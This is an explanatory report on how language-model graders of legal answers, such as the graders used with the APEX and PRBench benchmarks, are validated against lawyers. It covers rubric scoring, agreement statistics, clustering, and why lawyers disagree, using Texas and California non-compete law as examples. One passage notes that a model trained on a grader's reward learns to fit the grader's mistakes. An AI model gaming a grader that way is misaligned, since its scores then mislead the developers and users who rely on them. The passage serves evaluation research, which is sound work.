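# Validating language-model graders of legal answers against practicing lawyers

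## What a language-model grader does and what it means to validate one

A language-model grader is a language model that marks answers written by other language models. Developers use graders when there is no answer key, which is the case for most legal work, such as research memoranda, client advice, contract drafts and bar-exam essays. Papers usually call such a system an "LLM judge", but this report uses "grader" to avoid confusion with judges in court. In a validation study, lawyers and a grader mark the same answers, and the researchers compare the marks.

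### A rubric in use

A rubric is the list of criteria used to mark one answer, and each criterion is a single statement that the answer either meets or does not meet. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete legal rubric from the work on APEX, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) that the company Mercor built with bankers, consultants, lawyers and physicians.

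The task, number 1045, calls for a memorandum of at most 1,500 words. The client is the widower and sole heir of a musician who died in 2007. On December 31, 1988, she signed a contract with Warner Music Group, and three albums followed. The contract describes her as an independent contractor and the recordings as "works made for hire", a category of US copyright law in which the employer or commissioning party counts as the author. The widower wants to know whether he owns the copyrights in the recordings and, if not, whether he can get them back.

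According to the rubric, the recordings are not works made for hire just because the contract calls them that. An independent contractor's work can be made for hire only if it falls into one of nine categories listed in the Copyright Act, and sound recordings are not among them. The musician was therefore the first owner. She assigned her rights to the company, so the client owns nothing now. But the Act lets an author's heirs end such an assignment during a five-year window that begins 35 years after it, and for these albums the window runs from January 1, 2024, to December 31, 2028.

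The rubric breaks this reasoning into 22 criteria. Criterion 7 requires the memo to conclude that the albums are not works made for hire, and criterion 10 requires it to conclude that the client does not currently own the copyrights. Criterion 20 requires it to mention that the Copyright Office must record a copy of the termination notice before the termination takes effect. Three criteria on form require the answer to look like a legal memorandum, keep to the word limit, and cite its sources in Bluebook style, the usual American format.

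A grader typically receives the question, the answer and one criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". It repeats this for each criterion, so a memo with 22 criteria gets 22 separate marks. Bencheck and colleagues give the APEX grader the criterion and the answer but not the question. They instruct it to return 1 if the answer "fully satisfies" the criterion and 0 if it does not, and to explain why in two or three sentences that point to evidence in the answer.

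Because the grader doesn't see the question, each criterion has to contain everything the grader needs. Criterion 10 does, but Criterion 22, on accurate citations, is harder to apply because the grader sees the citations but not the cited documents. The word "fully" also makes the grading strict. Criterion 5 covers both routes to work-for-hire status and all nine statutory kinds of work, so a memo that lists eight of the nine gets a 0 if the grader follows its instruction literally, even though a practicing lawyer might well accept it.

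Some graders give a whole-answer score, meaning one number or a few for an entire answer, instead of grading criterion by criterion. In *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German case solutions, the grader receives the task, a reference solution and the answer, and scores ten dimensions such as issue identification, legal grounding and organization. The dimension scores add up to a total out of 100, which is converted to the German scale of 0 to 18 points. A lawyer who wants to check this kind of grader has no single statement to confirm or reject.

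### From marks to a score

In APEX, the score is the share of criteria that the answer meets. A memo that meets 18 of the 22 criteria scores 82 percent, whichever four it missed. It loses 4.5 points if it isn't formatted as a memorandum, and the same if it mistakenly treats the albums as works made for hire. The APEX rubrics contain no negative criteria, so a memo can meet every criterion, include a paragraph of invented law and still score 100 percent. Bencheck and colleagues acknowledge this gap, though they found no systematic sign of false claims when they read high-scoring answers.

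Weights deal with both problems. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of finance and law tasks from the company Scale AI (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), rubric writers gave each criterion a whole number from −10 to +10, excluding zero. They first chose a level of importance and then a number within it: +8 to +10 for points without which the answer fails, +4 to +7 for important ones, +1 to +3 for useful extras, and the same bands below zero for faults. A negative criterion describes something a good answer should not contain, such as a discussion of a tax provision that has no bearing on the question. Marking a negative criterion "met" therefore counts against the answer, because it records that the fault is present.

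The score of one answer is

**score = (sum of the weights of all criteria met) ÷ (sum of all positive weights)**

A rubric might have four criteria, weighted +10, +6, +4 and −5, so that the positive weights add up to 20. Two readers could mark the same answer and differ only on the negative criterion, which penalizes discussing an irrelevant provision, because one counts a passing mention as discussion and the other does not.

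| Criterion | Weight | First reader | Second reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | met | met |
| 2 | +6 | not met | not met |
| 3 | +4 | met | met |
| 4 | −5 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | (10 + 4 − 5) ÷ 20 = **0.45** | (10 + 4) ÷ 20 = **0.70** |

The readers agree on three of the four criteria, but their scores still differ by a quarter of the scale. In general, a disagreement on one criterion changes the score by the size of that criterion's weight divided by the sum of the positive weights. If the readers had disagreed on the first criterion instead, the gap would have been 0.50, and on the third it would have been 0.20. Readers can therefore agree on the same number of criteria and end up with different gaps between their scores.

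Scores are normally clipped to the range from 0 to 1. Only the lower limit has any effect, because no answer can collect more than all the positive weights, but an answer that meets only the negative criterion scores −5 ÷ 20, or −0.25. The order of clipping and averaging affects the result. Akyürek and colleagues average a model's scores over all tasks and clip only the average, so a model that scores −0.25 on one task and 0.45 on another averages 0.10. Clipping each answer separately would raise the −0.25 to zero and the average to 0.225.

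To compare categories of criteria, the same researchers use a different formula, which measures each answer from the worst possible result instead of from zero. With the same marks, the two readers' scores become 0.56 and 0.76, so a score means little unless its formula is known.

### What developers do with the scores

The older use of language-model graders is to rank models. In the extended edition of APEX, ten models each answered 100 law tasks eight times. With about 14 criteria per task, the law part alone required roughly 112,000 marks, far more than anyone would pay lawyers to make. In *APEX-Agents*, Vidgen, Mann and colleagues (2026) apply the approach to agents, which are models that work through files and software by themselves. They rank eight agents on tasks that investment bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers devised, and they have published the rubrics.

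The other use of a grader is to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, each answer receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. When a grader supplies the reward, the reward is the rubric score, so the model learns to write answers that the grader marks as meeting the rubric's criteria, even when the grader is wrong.

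Akyürek and colleagues say researchers are still exploring the use of rubrics in training, and they offer their own collection partly for that purpose. A grader's mistakes affect rankings and training differently. One wrong mark among thousands has little effect on a ranking, but a repeated mistake can change it if the mistake helps some models more than others. If the grader repeats a mistake during training, the model learns to write answers that fit the mistake.

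### What a validation study can answer

People who ask whether a grader is any good may have any of these questions in mind:

- Is the rubric sound? Are its criteria legally correct, relevant and complete?
- Does the grader apply the rubric as a lawyer would?
- Does the score track the quality of the legal work?

On its most natural reading, criterion 21 of the copyright rubric sets a deadline two years too late. It calls for a recommendation that the client serve his termination notice as soon as possible and before the end of 2028, with termination to take effect two years after service. Elsewhere, the same rubric gives December 31, 2028, as the end of the window in which termination may take effect, and requires at least two years between notice and effect. The client must therefore serve his notice by the end of 2026.

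A copyright lawyer who reviewed the rubric would want that criterion rewritten, which is a matter of soundness. Suppose a careful memo advises the client to serve notice immediately, and in any case before the end of 2026. Whether this meets criterion 21 is a question of application. One reader will say it does, since 2026 comes before the end of 2028, and another will say it doesn't, since the memo sets a different deadline. If the lawyer and the grader both mark the criterion unmet, they agree perfectly, but the careful memo loses the mark. A memo that gives the 2028 deadline earns it, even though a client who relied on that memo and waited until 2027 would have lost his chance to recover the recordings. Marks on criterion 21 do not record this failure of quality.

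A validation study tests whether the grader applies a rubric the way practicing lawyers do. Because both use the same rubric, a flaw in it affects both sets of marks, and comparing them won't reveal it. The level of agreement therefore doesn't show whether the rubric is good.

Testing whether criteria are sound requires a separate study in which experts assess the criteria rather than the answers. In one such study, by Akyürek and colleagues, experts reviewed the criteria for tasks they had not written and endorsed 93.9 percent of them as well constructed, accurate and relevant. This figure measures experts' agreement with the criteria, not with a grader; the researchers tested their graders separately. The median law rubric in PRBench has 17 criteria, so if the rate in law is the same as in the whole collection, a typical rubric contains about one criterion that an outside expert would reject.

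Quality is the hardest of the three to test because it requires a standard outside the rubric. Bencheck and colleagues warn that their scores may not correspond to value in practice. A response that scores 60 percent does not deliver 60 percent of the value of a perfect one and may be useless, and the lawyers they worked with suspect that a model's work does not help below certain thresholds. For example, a memo that gets the law right but the deadline wrong is dangerous. Some studies compare a grader's scores with grades or preferences that lawyers gave without using the rubric. These studies come closer to testing quality, but when the grader and the lawyers disagree, the comparison alone does not show whether the grader or the rubric is at fault.

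In *SoK*, a survey of graders for legal answers, Nagl (2026) makes a similar distinction for rubrics drafted by a language model. He wants researchers to validate the rubric, its application to real answers, and the whole workflow in which a human examiner uses the grader's proposals. The workflow matters mainly to universities and examination boards, since benchmarks have no person who signs the final grade. Nagl treats agreement as evidence of validity but not proof, because human graders disagree among themselves and a grader can be consistently wrong.

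### Who counts as the lawyer

Grading "as a lawyer would" does not specify which lawyer, and the studies in Nagl's overview use different human comparisons. Researchers have compared graders with the professor who set the exam, the majority of three attorneys, bar examiners, an official examination committee and research assistants. Several of the studies refer only to "experts", and one compared its grader only with other language models.

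The possible raters' titles guarantee different levels of legal training and experience. A licensed practitioner has been admitted to practice in at least one jurisdiction and is accountable for the advice he gives. A law professor knows the doctrine and has marked hundreds of exams, but for what a student ought to show, which is not always what a client needs. A law graduate has a degree but may have no license or experience with clients. A law student has completed only part of the degree. The least qualified rater is a researcher with no legal training who marks the sample for his own paper.

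PRBench's legal "experts" all hold a JD, the American law degree, or its equivalent abroad. Many of them may practice, but the stated requirement does not include a license, so readers can be sure only that they are law graduates. The people who wrote the APEX tasks had on average more than seven years of experience in their industries, and passed an interview and a paid test before they joined. This is better evidence of practical experience, but it describes the people who wrote the rubrics, who may not be the same people who check a grader's marks.

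Some criteria take no legal training to check, since anyone can count 1,500 words. But criterion 12 of the copyright rubric requires a memo to state that an author cannot waive the right to terminate, and a memo may make that point in the language of the statute, which allows termination "notwithstanding any agreement to the contrary". A copyright lawyer sees that this meets the criterion, but a reader without legal training looks for the word "waive", does not find it and marks the criterion as not met. If the grader makes the same mistake, the study will count it as agreement.

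Validation results carry over only to the kind of person who marked the answers. A grader that agrees with law students may not agree with the partner who supervises them. Even using licensed lawyers helps only within limits, because a license covers one jurisdiction and most practitioners know only a few fields well. The tasks in PRBench touch on 114 countries and dependencies, and Akyürek and colleagues restricted contributors to topics within their own expertise for a similar reason.

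It also matters whether the rater wrote the rubric. A rater who wrote it remembers what each criterion was supposed to mean and marks accordingly, while an outside lawyer, like the language-model grader, has only the rubric's wording.

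## How agreement between a grader and lawyers is measured

Researchers use a single number to summarize how closely the grader's marks match the lawyers'. They can choose among several measures, and for the same set of marks, agreement can look excellent on one measure and poor on another.

### Raw agreement, kappa and macro F1 on one table

*Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) has a table small enough to work through by hand. Its benchmark contains questions about South Korean fire-safety regulations that members of the public sent to the National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered the questions and graded each answer against the official one, giving 1 if it was correct and sufficiently complete and 0 otherwise. Human raters then marked the same answers.

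Those raters were two of the paper's authors. Chae and colleagues argue that the rating did not need specialized legal expertise because the raters had the official answer and the relevant provisions. The table is therefore useful as an example of the arithmetic, but it is not evidence about how lawyers mark.

| | Humans: correct | Humans: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
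| **Grader: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| **Total** | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

Raw agreement is the sum of the two cells in which the marks coincide:

**raw agreement = share both mark "correct" + share both mark "incorrect"**

Agreement here is 61.2 + 27.1 = 88.3 percent. This is the only agreement figure the paper gives for the grader, but the other measures can be calculated from the same four cells.

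Raw agreement includes luck. Two raters who marked at random, without reading anything, would still coincide on some items. Cohen's kappa estimates how many from each rater's totals. The grader marks 62.1 percent of the answers correct and the humans mark 72.0 percent correct. If the two sets of marks were unrelated, both would be "correct" on 0.621 × 0.720, or 44.7 percent of the answers, and both "incorrect" on 0.379 × 0.280, or 10.6 percent. Chance agreement is therefore 55.3 percent. Kappa measures how far the raters get from there toward perfect agreement:

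**kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

For the table, this is (0.883 − 0.553) ÷ (1 − 0.553), or about 0.74.

Macro F1 starts from a separate score for each of the two marks:

**F1 for a mark = (2 × share on which both give it) ÷ (2 × share on which both give it + share on which they disagree)**

The disagreements add up to 11.7 percent. F1 is 122.4 ÷ 134.1, or 0.91, for "correct" and 54.2 ÷ 65.9, or 0.82, for "incorrect". Macro F1 is the plain average of the two, about 0.87. F1 is lower for "incorrect" because the humans accepted more than a quarter of the answers the grader rejected.

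None of these measures shows whether the grader is stricter or more lenient than the humans. In the table, answers that only the humans accepted outnumber answers that only the grader accepted by twelve to one. If the two cells changed places, the grader would be lenient instead of strict, but raw agreement, kappa and macro F1 would stay the same. The pass rates do show the difference, since the grader passes 62.1 percent of the answers and the humans pass 72.0 percent. Chae and colleagues trace much of this strictness to short official answers, because the grader tended to reject answers more specific than the official one.

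The paper also reports two similar figures that are not directly comparable. The two human raters' kappa of 0.88 with each other is corrected for chance, but the grader's 88.3 percent agreement is not. The grader's kappa is 0.74, compared with 0.88 between the humans. If each human marked about 72 percent of the answers correct, their raw agreement would be roughly 95 percent, compared with the grader's 88 percent.

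### Lopsided marks

Kappa depends heavily on how evenly the marks divide between met and unmet. Suppose a lawyer and a grader agree on 90 of 100 criteria. If each marks half the criteria as met, chance agreement is 50 percent and kappa is 0.80. If each marks nine in ten as met, chance agreement rises to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent, and kappa falls to 0.44.

Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, but the lower kappa reflects a real weakness. In the lopsided case, the grader agrees with only five of the lawyer's ten "not met" marks, which is a concern for a developer who wants the grader to catch failures. Kappa becomes uninformative when the rarer mark hardly occurs, because it then depends on a handful of items.

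In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract and summarize the legal issues in Italian tax-court judgments. Two experts with doctorates in tax law rated the results from 1 to 5. The agreement figures for these ratings compare the experts with each other, not with a grader. On the form of the summaries, the experts gave identical ratings for 78.6 percent of 28 issues and never differed by more than one point, yet kappa was −0.11, which means slightly less agreement than expected by chance.

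Only one pattern of ratings fits the published averages and agreement rates. Both experts gave 22 summaries a 5. One expert gave a 4 to four of the other six, and the other expert gave a 4 to the remaining two, so no summary got a 4 from both. If both had given a 4 to just one of the same summaries, with each expert's number of 4s unchanged, kappa would have been 0.26. The experts agreed least often on how general or specific the statement of the issue was, but kappa was higher for that rating, at 0.40, because the scores were more spread out. Both experts gave every outcome description a 5, which leaves kappa undefined.

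Piccioli and colleagues therefore prefer a coefficient by the statistician Kilem Gwet, which comes as AC1 for plain categories and AC2 for graded scales. For the form of the summaries, AC2 was 0.98. AC1 has the same structure as kappa but a different chance term. For yes-or-no marks it is

**chance agreement = 2 × p × (1 − p)**

where p is the average share of items that the two raters mark "met". As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* points out, this term can never exceed 0.5. It shrinks as marks become lopsided, while kappa's chance term grows. In AgreeStat's *Agreement Coefficients for Nominal Ratings*, a textbook chapter, Gwet objects that multiplying the two raters' totals gives a probability of agreement only if their ratings are independent. Two competent people who read the same answer do not rate independently. If both mark nearly everything "met", the likeliest reason is that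 the answers met nearly everything.

That defense works for careful raters, but a validation study cannot assume the grader is careful. Suppose a lawyer marks 90 of 100 criteria "met" and a useless grader marks all 100 "met". The last column of this table gives the results.

| | Agree on 90 of 100, half of them met | Agree on 90 of 100, nine in ten met | Grader marks everything "met" |
|---|---|---|---|
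| Raw agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.00 |
| Macro F1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The useless grader has the highest AC1 of the three. Its kappa and macro F1 are both low because it never identifies a failure.

Statisticians still disagree about which coefficient to use. According to the summary in *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026), Konstantinidis, Le and Gao found in simulations that AC1 often varies less from sample to sample than kappa, and they recommend it for small samples with lopsided marks. Vach and Gerke reply that AC1 uses a different model of chance, so replacing kappa with it changes what the researcher is measuring. Their objection matters more for graders, because a stable coefficient is little help if a grader can score well on it without reading the answers. Researchers can avoid much of the dispute by publishing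 all four cells, from which readers can calculate any of these measures.

Many papers describe kappa with verbal labels from Landis and Koch, who called 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged these boundaries were arbitrary. The same 90 percent raw agreement gives a "substantial" kappa when half the criteria are met and a "moderate" one when nine in ten are. The useless grader's AC1 of 0.89 would be "almost perfect" on this scale, and *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the labels for AC1 at all.

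### Scales with more than two grades

When raters score on a scale, raw agreement and the basic form of kappa treat a 3 against a 4 as no closer than a 1 against a 4. Krippendorff's alpha can weight disagreements by size, so that on an ordered scale a near miss counts much less than a wide gap. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if the same ratings were shuffled at random among the items. It also works with more than two raters and with missing ratings, so it suits a panel of lawyers who divide the work. For two raters and yes-or-no marks, it is usually close to kappa.

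Rank correlation compares only the order of the scores, not their level. The usual version, Spearman's, replaces each score with its rank and measures how closely the two rankings match, from −1 for reversed order to 1 for identical order. If a lawyer gives four answers 50, 60, 70 and 80 points and a grader gives them 70, 80, 90 and 100, the rank correlation is 1, but because the grader's scores are 20 points higher, it would pass some answers that the lawyer fails. Kendall's tau compares the number of pairs of items that the two raters put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders.

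Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, calculated several measures for six graders in work for the legal research service Bloomberg Law. Humans and graders rated search results for legal queries from 1 to 4, whereas most validation studies use answers. The three graders below are models from 2023 and 2024, so their results are useful for comparing the measures but don't indicate how well current models grade.

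| Grader | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.68 |

GPT-4o matched the human rating only 56 percent of the time, but its alpha of 0.70 suggests that many of its misses were small. Llama 2 matched the human rating on about a quarter of the items, which is what uniform guessing on a four-point scale would achieve. But its rank correlation with the human ratings was higher than Claude 3 Opus's, so it must have used the scale differently from the humans, for example by rating consistently too high or too low. Claude had the higher alpha, so a developer's choice between these two graders would depend on which measure they used.

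Pradhan and colleagues recommend AC2 for lopsided ratings, together with a rank correlation. Using both is safer than using AC2 alone, because a grader that gives every item the same rating produces no ranking to correlate. Which measure should count most depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know which of several models is best only needs the grader to rank them correctly, whereas an examiner who awards pass marks also needs the ratings to be at the right level.

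### What "as good as another lawyer" means

Researchers often compare how often a grader agrees with lawyers to a baseline of how often lawyers agree with each other. If two lawyers agree on 80 percent of the criteria, and the grader agrees with each of them on 80 percent, researchers may conclude that the grader is as good as another lawyer. This claim is weaker than it may sound because the baseline includes the lawyers' own mistakes.

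Assume that every criterion has one right mark, that both lawyers get it wrong at the same rate e, and that their errors are independent. With yes-or-no marks, the lawyers agree when both are right and also when both are wrong:

**(1 − e)² + e² = 0.80**

The solution is e = 0.113, so each lawyer errs on about 11 percent of the criteria. (The other solution, 0.887, would mean that the lawyers are wrong on most criteria.) A perfect grader would differ from a lawyer only where the lawyer errs, so it would agree with each lawyer about 89 percent of the time.

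If a grader makes independent errors at a rate g, and lawyers make errors at a rate e, the grader agrees with a lawyer on a share (1 − e)(1 − g) + eg of the criteria. At 80 percent agreement, g is 11 percent, the same as the lawyers' error rate. At 85 percent, g is only about 5 percent. So a grader that matches the baseline makes errors as often as the lawyers do, and a more accurate grader would exceed it. Piccioli and colleagues call the agreement between their two experts the "natural ceiling" for judging the model's extraction of issues, but under these assumptions agreement could be higher.

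Lawyers' error rate is higher than this estimate if they tend to make the same errors. When two lawyers give different yes-or-no marks, exactly one of them is wrong. If they disagree on 20 percent of the criteria and have equal error rates, each is wrong alone on 10 percent. A lawyer's full error rate also includes the criteria on which both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this adds only 1.3 percentage points, for a total of about 11 percent. But lawyers who learned the same outdated rule, or who skim long answers in the same way, will be wrong together more often.

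Suppose the two lawyers are both wrong on 12 percent of the criteria. They still agree on 80 percent, but each now errs on 22 percent. A perfect grader would agree with each lawyer on only 78 percent, less than the lawyers agree with each other. A grader that repeats their shared mistakes but is right everywhere else would agree with each lawyer on 90 percent and appear much better than the perfect one. Because the lawyers agree with each other on 80 percent in all of these cases, a researcher can't use that figure to determine which case applies.

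Hard criteria have a similar effect even if the lawyers share no mistaken belief. Suppose 40 percent of the criteria are so unclear that each of two lawyers in effect tosses a coin, and both are always right on the rest. They agree on all of the 60 percent and half of the 40, which again makes 80 percent. If the unclear criteria have a right mark at all, a perfect grader would also agree with each lawyer on 80 percent.

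Comparing a grader with a panel introduces a different distortion. If the grader and the lawyers each err independently on 11 percent of the criteria, the majority of three lawyers is wrong on only 3.5 percent, and the grader agrees with that majority on 86 percent. Comparing this figure with the 80 percent agreement between two lawyers would wrongly suggest that the grader does better than a lawyer. The fair comparison is with a lawyer outside the panel, who would also reach 86 percent. The alternative annotator test formalizes this idea by leaving out one human rater at a time and checking whether the grader matches the remaining raters as well as that person does.

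### How many marks a study really has

Validation studies can report large numbers of marks from few tasks. Two answers to one task, marked against a rubric of 17 criteria (the median for law in PRBench), yield 34 marks. A study with 100 tasks and 35 marks per task has 3,500 marks, but they are not independent, because all the marks on one task depend on the same area of law and the same wording. If a lawyer and a grader read the deadline in criterion 21 of the copyright rubric differently, they will probably disagree on every memo that advises serving notice by the end of 2026, so one misunderstanding is counted as several disagreements.

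Statisticians call this clustering, and they measure its cost with the design effect:

**design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ**

Here m is the number of marks per task, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly agreement on one mark is linked to agreement on the others in the same task. It is 0 if agreement on one mark makes agreement on the others no more likely, and 1 if a grader that agrees with the lawyer on one mark in a task agrees on all of them. With m = 35 and an assumed ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 34 × 0.1 = 4.4. The 3,500 marks then carry as much information as about 795 independent marks (3,500 ÷ 4.4).

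At 80 percent raw agreement, the 95 percent confidence interval is about ±1.3 percentage points if clustering is ignored and ±2.8 points once the design effect is included. A two-point lead over the lawyer baseline would therefore look reliable only if clustering were ignored. Researchers should estimate ρ from their own data, because a value of 0.05 would leave about 1,300 effective marks and a value of 0.3 only about 310.

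Adding marks on the same tasks raises the effective number only up to a limit. With 100 tasks and a ρ of 0.1, it stays below 1,000 however many criteria or answers the researchers add. Spreading the same 3,500 marks over 200 tasks instead of 100 raises the effective number from 795 to about 1,320. When lawyers' time is the main expense, it is usually better spent on new tasks than on more answers to old ones.

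Researchers can also allow for clustering by resampling whole judgments, which doesn't require choosing a value for ρ. Piccioli and colleagues drew judgments at random from their sample, with repeats allowed, until they had a new sample of the original size. Each judgment kept all its issues and citations. They recalculated their scores, repeated the process 10,000 times, and took the middle 95 percent of the results as the confidence interval. On 20 judgments, the F1 score between the model's list of issues and one expert's was 72.7 percent, with an interval from 56.4 to 91.2. Between the two experts it was 88.1 percent, with an interval from 79.2 to 97.8. The intervals overlap widely, and estimating how far the model falls short would require an interval for the difference between the two scores.

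A model's output can also vary from one run to the next. When Piccioli and colleagues repeated the extraction on all 50 judgments in their validation set with identical settings, the two runs matched on issues with an F1 of only 78.3 percent, which is within the range of the model's scores against the experts. Some of the model's apparent disagreement with experts may therefore be variation between runs. A validation study can measure this variation by running its grader several times on the same answers.

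If two lawyers mark everything, a confidence interval computed by resampling tasks shows how the result might change with other tasks, but not with other lawyers. Generalizing to practicing lawyers requires a sample of lawyers as well, and two is a very small sample even if each has marked thousands of criteria.

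## Why two lawyers grade the same answer differently

When two lawyers mark one criterion differently, one of them may have been careless. But lawyers who know the law and read every word of an answer also differ. The usual explanations are jurisdiction, interpretive judgment and drafting style, and priorities are a fourth:

- Jurisdiction: the law differs by place, and the two lawyers have different places in mind.
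- Interpretive judgment: both lawyers apply the same law, but its text supports more than one reading.
- Drafting style: both accept the substance of the answer, but they have different views of good legal writing.
- Priorities: both accept what the answer says and how it says it, but they have different views of which points matter to the client.

If two lawyers have read the same answer and the same law, and both still stand by their marks, carelessness does not explain their disagreement. A lawyer who overlooked a sentence near the end of a long answer will change her mark once someone points it out, and one who did not know a rule will change hers once she has read it.

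Suppose a sales manager at a software company asks a model whether the non-compete clause in her employment contract is enforceable. The clause bars her from working for any competitor, anywhere in her state, for two years after she leaves. She has an offer from a competitor.

### Jurisdiction

A manager asks whether a noncompete clause is enforceable but doesn't name her state. The model answers that a court will enforce the clause if its limits on time, territory and activities are reasonable. One criterion requires the answer to give the correct legal test for enforceability. A Texas lawyer marks it met and a California lawyer marks it not met, each correctly applying their own state's law.

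A Texas statute makes a non-compete clause enforceable if it is part of, or ancillary to, an otherwise enforceable agreement and sets reasonable limits on time, geographical area and scope of activity. The limits must not restrain the employee more than necessary to protect the employer's goodwill or another business interest.

California has no such test for employees. Its statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 16600*, voids contracts that restrain anyone from a lawful profession, trade or business. Since January 2024 it has expressly voided employee non-competes "no matter how narrowly tailored", unless an exception in the same chapter applies. ECJ's *California Enacts Additional Restrictions on Employer Noncompete Agreements*, a law firm's summary, describes the exceptions as limited to the sale of ownership interests, so they would not help the manager's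 employer. Most states, by contrast, enforce reasonable non-competes, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a handbook for employers.

Both lawyers should mark the criterion met if the question names Texas and not met if it names California. Akyürek and colleagues ask the people who write PRBench tasks to hint at the jurisdiction. But naming one state may not be enough. Suppose the manager signed her contract and worked in Houston, but the new job is in Los Angeles. Under *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 16600.5* (Casemine), a clause that is void in California is unenforceable regardless of where and when the parties signed it. A Texas lawyer may still expect a Texas court to apply Texas law. So even when the question names both states, the lawyers can disagree about which state's law governs.

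The date can matter as much as the place. If the client were a nurse in Texas, a two-year, statewide clause signed today would fail. Under amendments that took effect on September 1, 2025, a nurse's non-compete must expire within a year, cover no more than a five-mile radius and let the nurse buy out the clause. A Texas lawyer who applied only the general test would have missed this rule, and she would correct her mark after reading the amendments.

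### Interpretive judgment

Now suppose the manager says that she works in Texas and will stay there. All her customers were in Houston, but she saw the company's confidential prices for the whole state. The model concludes that the statewide limit is broader than necessary, and a criterion requires the correct conclusion on that limit.

One lawyer marks the criterion met because the company could protect itself by keeping her away from its Houston customers, while another marks it not met because the price lists would help a competitor anywhere in Texas. Both are interpreting the same words, "reasonable" and "necessary", and the statute sets a mileage limit for nurses but not for sales managers.

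The statute does settle some related questions. Because the main purpose of the manager's contract is personal service, the employer has to prove that the clause passes the test. If the clause is too broad but otherwise valid, the court must narrow it and enforce the narrower version. A lawyer who marks an answer down for saying so has made a mistake about the law rather than interpreted it differently.

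Judges also read this statute differently. In *Light v. Centel Cellular Co. of Texas*, the trial court held a clause unenforceable, the court of appeals held it enforceable, and in 1994 the Texas Supreme Court held it unenforceable again. The Supreme Court accepted that the employer and employee had an otherwise enforceable agreement, but found that the clause was not ancillary to it or part of it.

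Bosis and Durst's *Recent Developments Regarding Covenants Not to Compete* recounts how lawyers split the statutory phrase "otherwise enforceable agreement at the time the agreement is made" into three requirements, each of which led to its own disputes. In 2006 the Texas Supreme Court was still considering what "at the time" means when an employer shares confidential information only after the employee has signed.

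### Drafting style and priorities

Suppose the model states the Texas test correctly, but in one dense paragraph that follows the wording of the statute and ends with the conclusion. A criterion requires the answer to be clear and well organized. A lawyer who learned to write in the order issue, rule, application, conclusion marks the criterion met. A colleague who writes mostly to clients wants the conclusion first and marks it not met. They agree on every legal statement in the answer, and the colleague would change her mark if the model only rearranged the paragraph.

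A lawyer's priorities concern what an answer should include. Suppose the model's answer is that the clause is probably too broad, that a court would narrow it, and that the manager should ask her employer for a written release before she accepts the offer. A criterion requires the answer to cover the points that matter most to the client. One lawyer marks the criterion as met because the manager now knows her legal position and what to do next.

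A lawyer who handles lawsuits marks it not met, because the answer omits what the employer could win in court. In Texas, a court that narrows an overbroad clause cannot award the employer damages for earlier breaches. It can only order the employee to comply from then on. This lawyer thinks the most useful thing to tell the manager is that if the clause is too broad, she risks losing the new job but not her savings. Both lawyers accept that the omitted point is correct and disagree only about whether the answer needed it.

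### What better wording can remove

The lawyers' marks should match after these changes, but part of each disagreement may survive.

| Cause | Criterion on which marks differ | Change that brings the marks together | What lawyers can still dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdiction | Gives the correct legal test | The question says she works in Texas and will stay there | Nothing, unless a second state is involved |
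| Interpretive judgment | Reaches the correct conclusion on the statewide limit | "States that the limit may be no broader than the employer's interest requires, and applies this to her job" | Whether the conclusion is right |
| Drafting style | Is clear and well organized | "States its conclusion in the first two sentences" | Whether that order is better |
| Priorities | Covers the points that matter most | "States that a court that narrows the clause cannot award damages for earlier breaches" | Whether the point belongs in the rubric, and with what weight |

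Naming the state supplies a missing fact. The other changes work because the rubric writer makes a choice that each lawyer would otherwise have made alone. For example, a lawyer who prefers the conclusion at the end can still mark a criterion met if it requires the conclusion to come first. With weighted rubrics, lawyers can still disagree about priorities, since one might give the damages point +9 and another +2.

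The rubric writer could also settle the interpretive question by requiring the answer to state that the statewide limit is broader than necessary. Both lawyers would then mark the criterion as met, even the one who believes the model's answer is wrong. Agreement would rise without either lawyer changing her view of Texas law. The milder rewording in the table doesn't force anyone to accept a doubtful conclusion, but it gives full credit to answers that reach opposite conclusions, and the manager needs to know which conclusion to rely on.

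### Whether a remaining difference is an error

If two careful lawyers still disagree about the statewide limit, researchers validating a grader have to decide whether one of them is wrong. Legal philosophers have argued about a more general version of this question for decades.

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that legal rules have an "open texture". General words have clear cases and borderline cases, and in the borderline cases the rule does not determine the answer. A rule against vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles or roller skates. A judge deciding such a case uses discretion. She can have good reasons for her decision, but the law did not require it before she made it.

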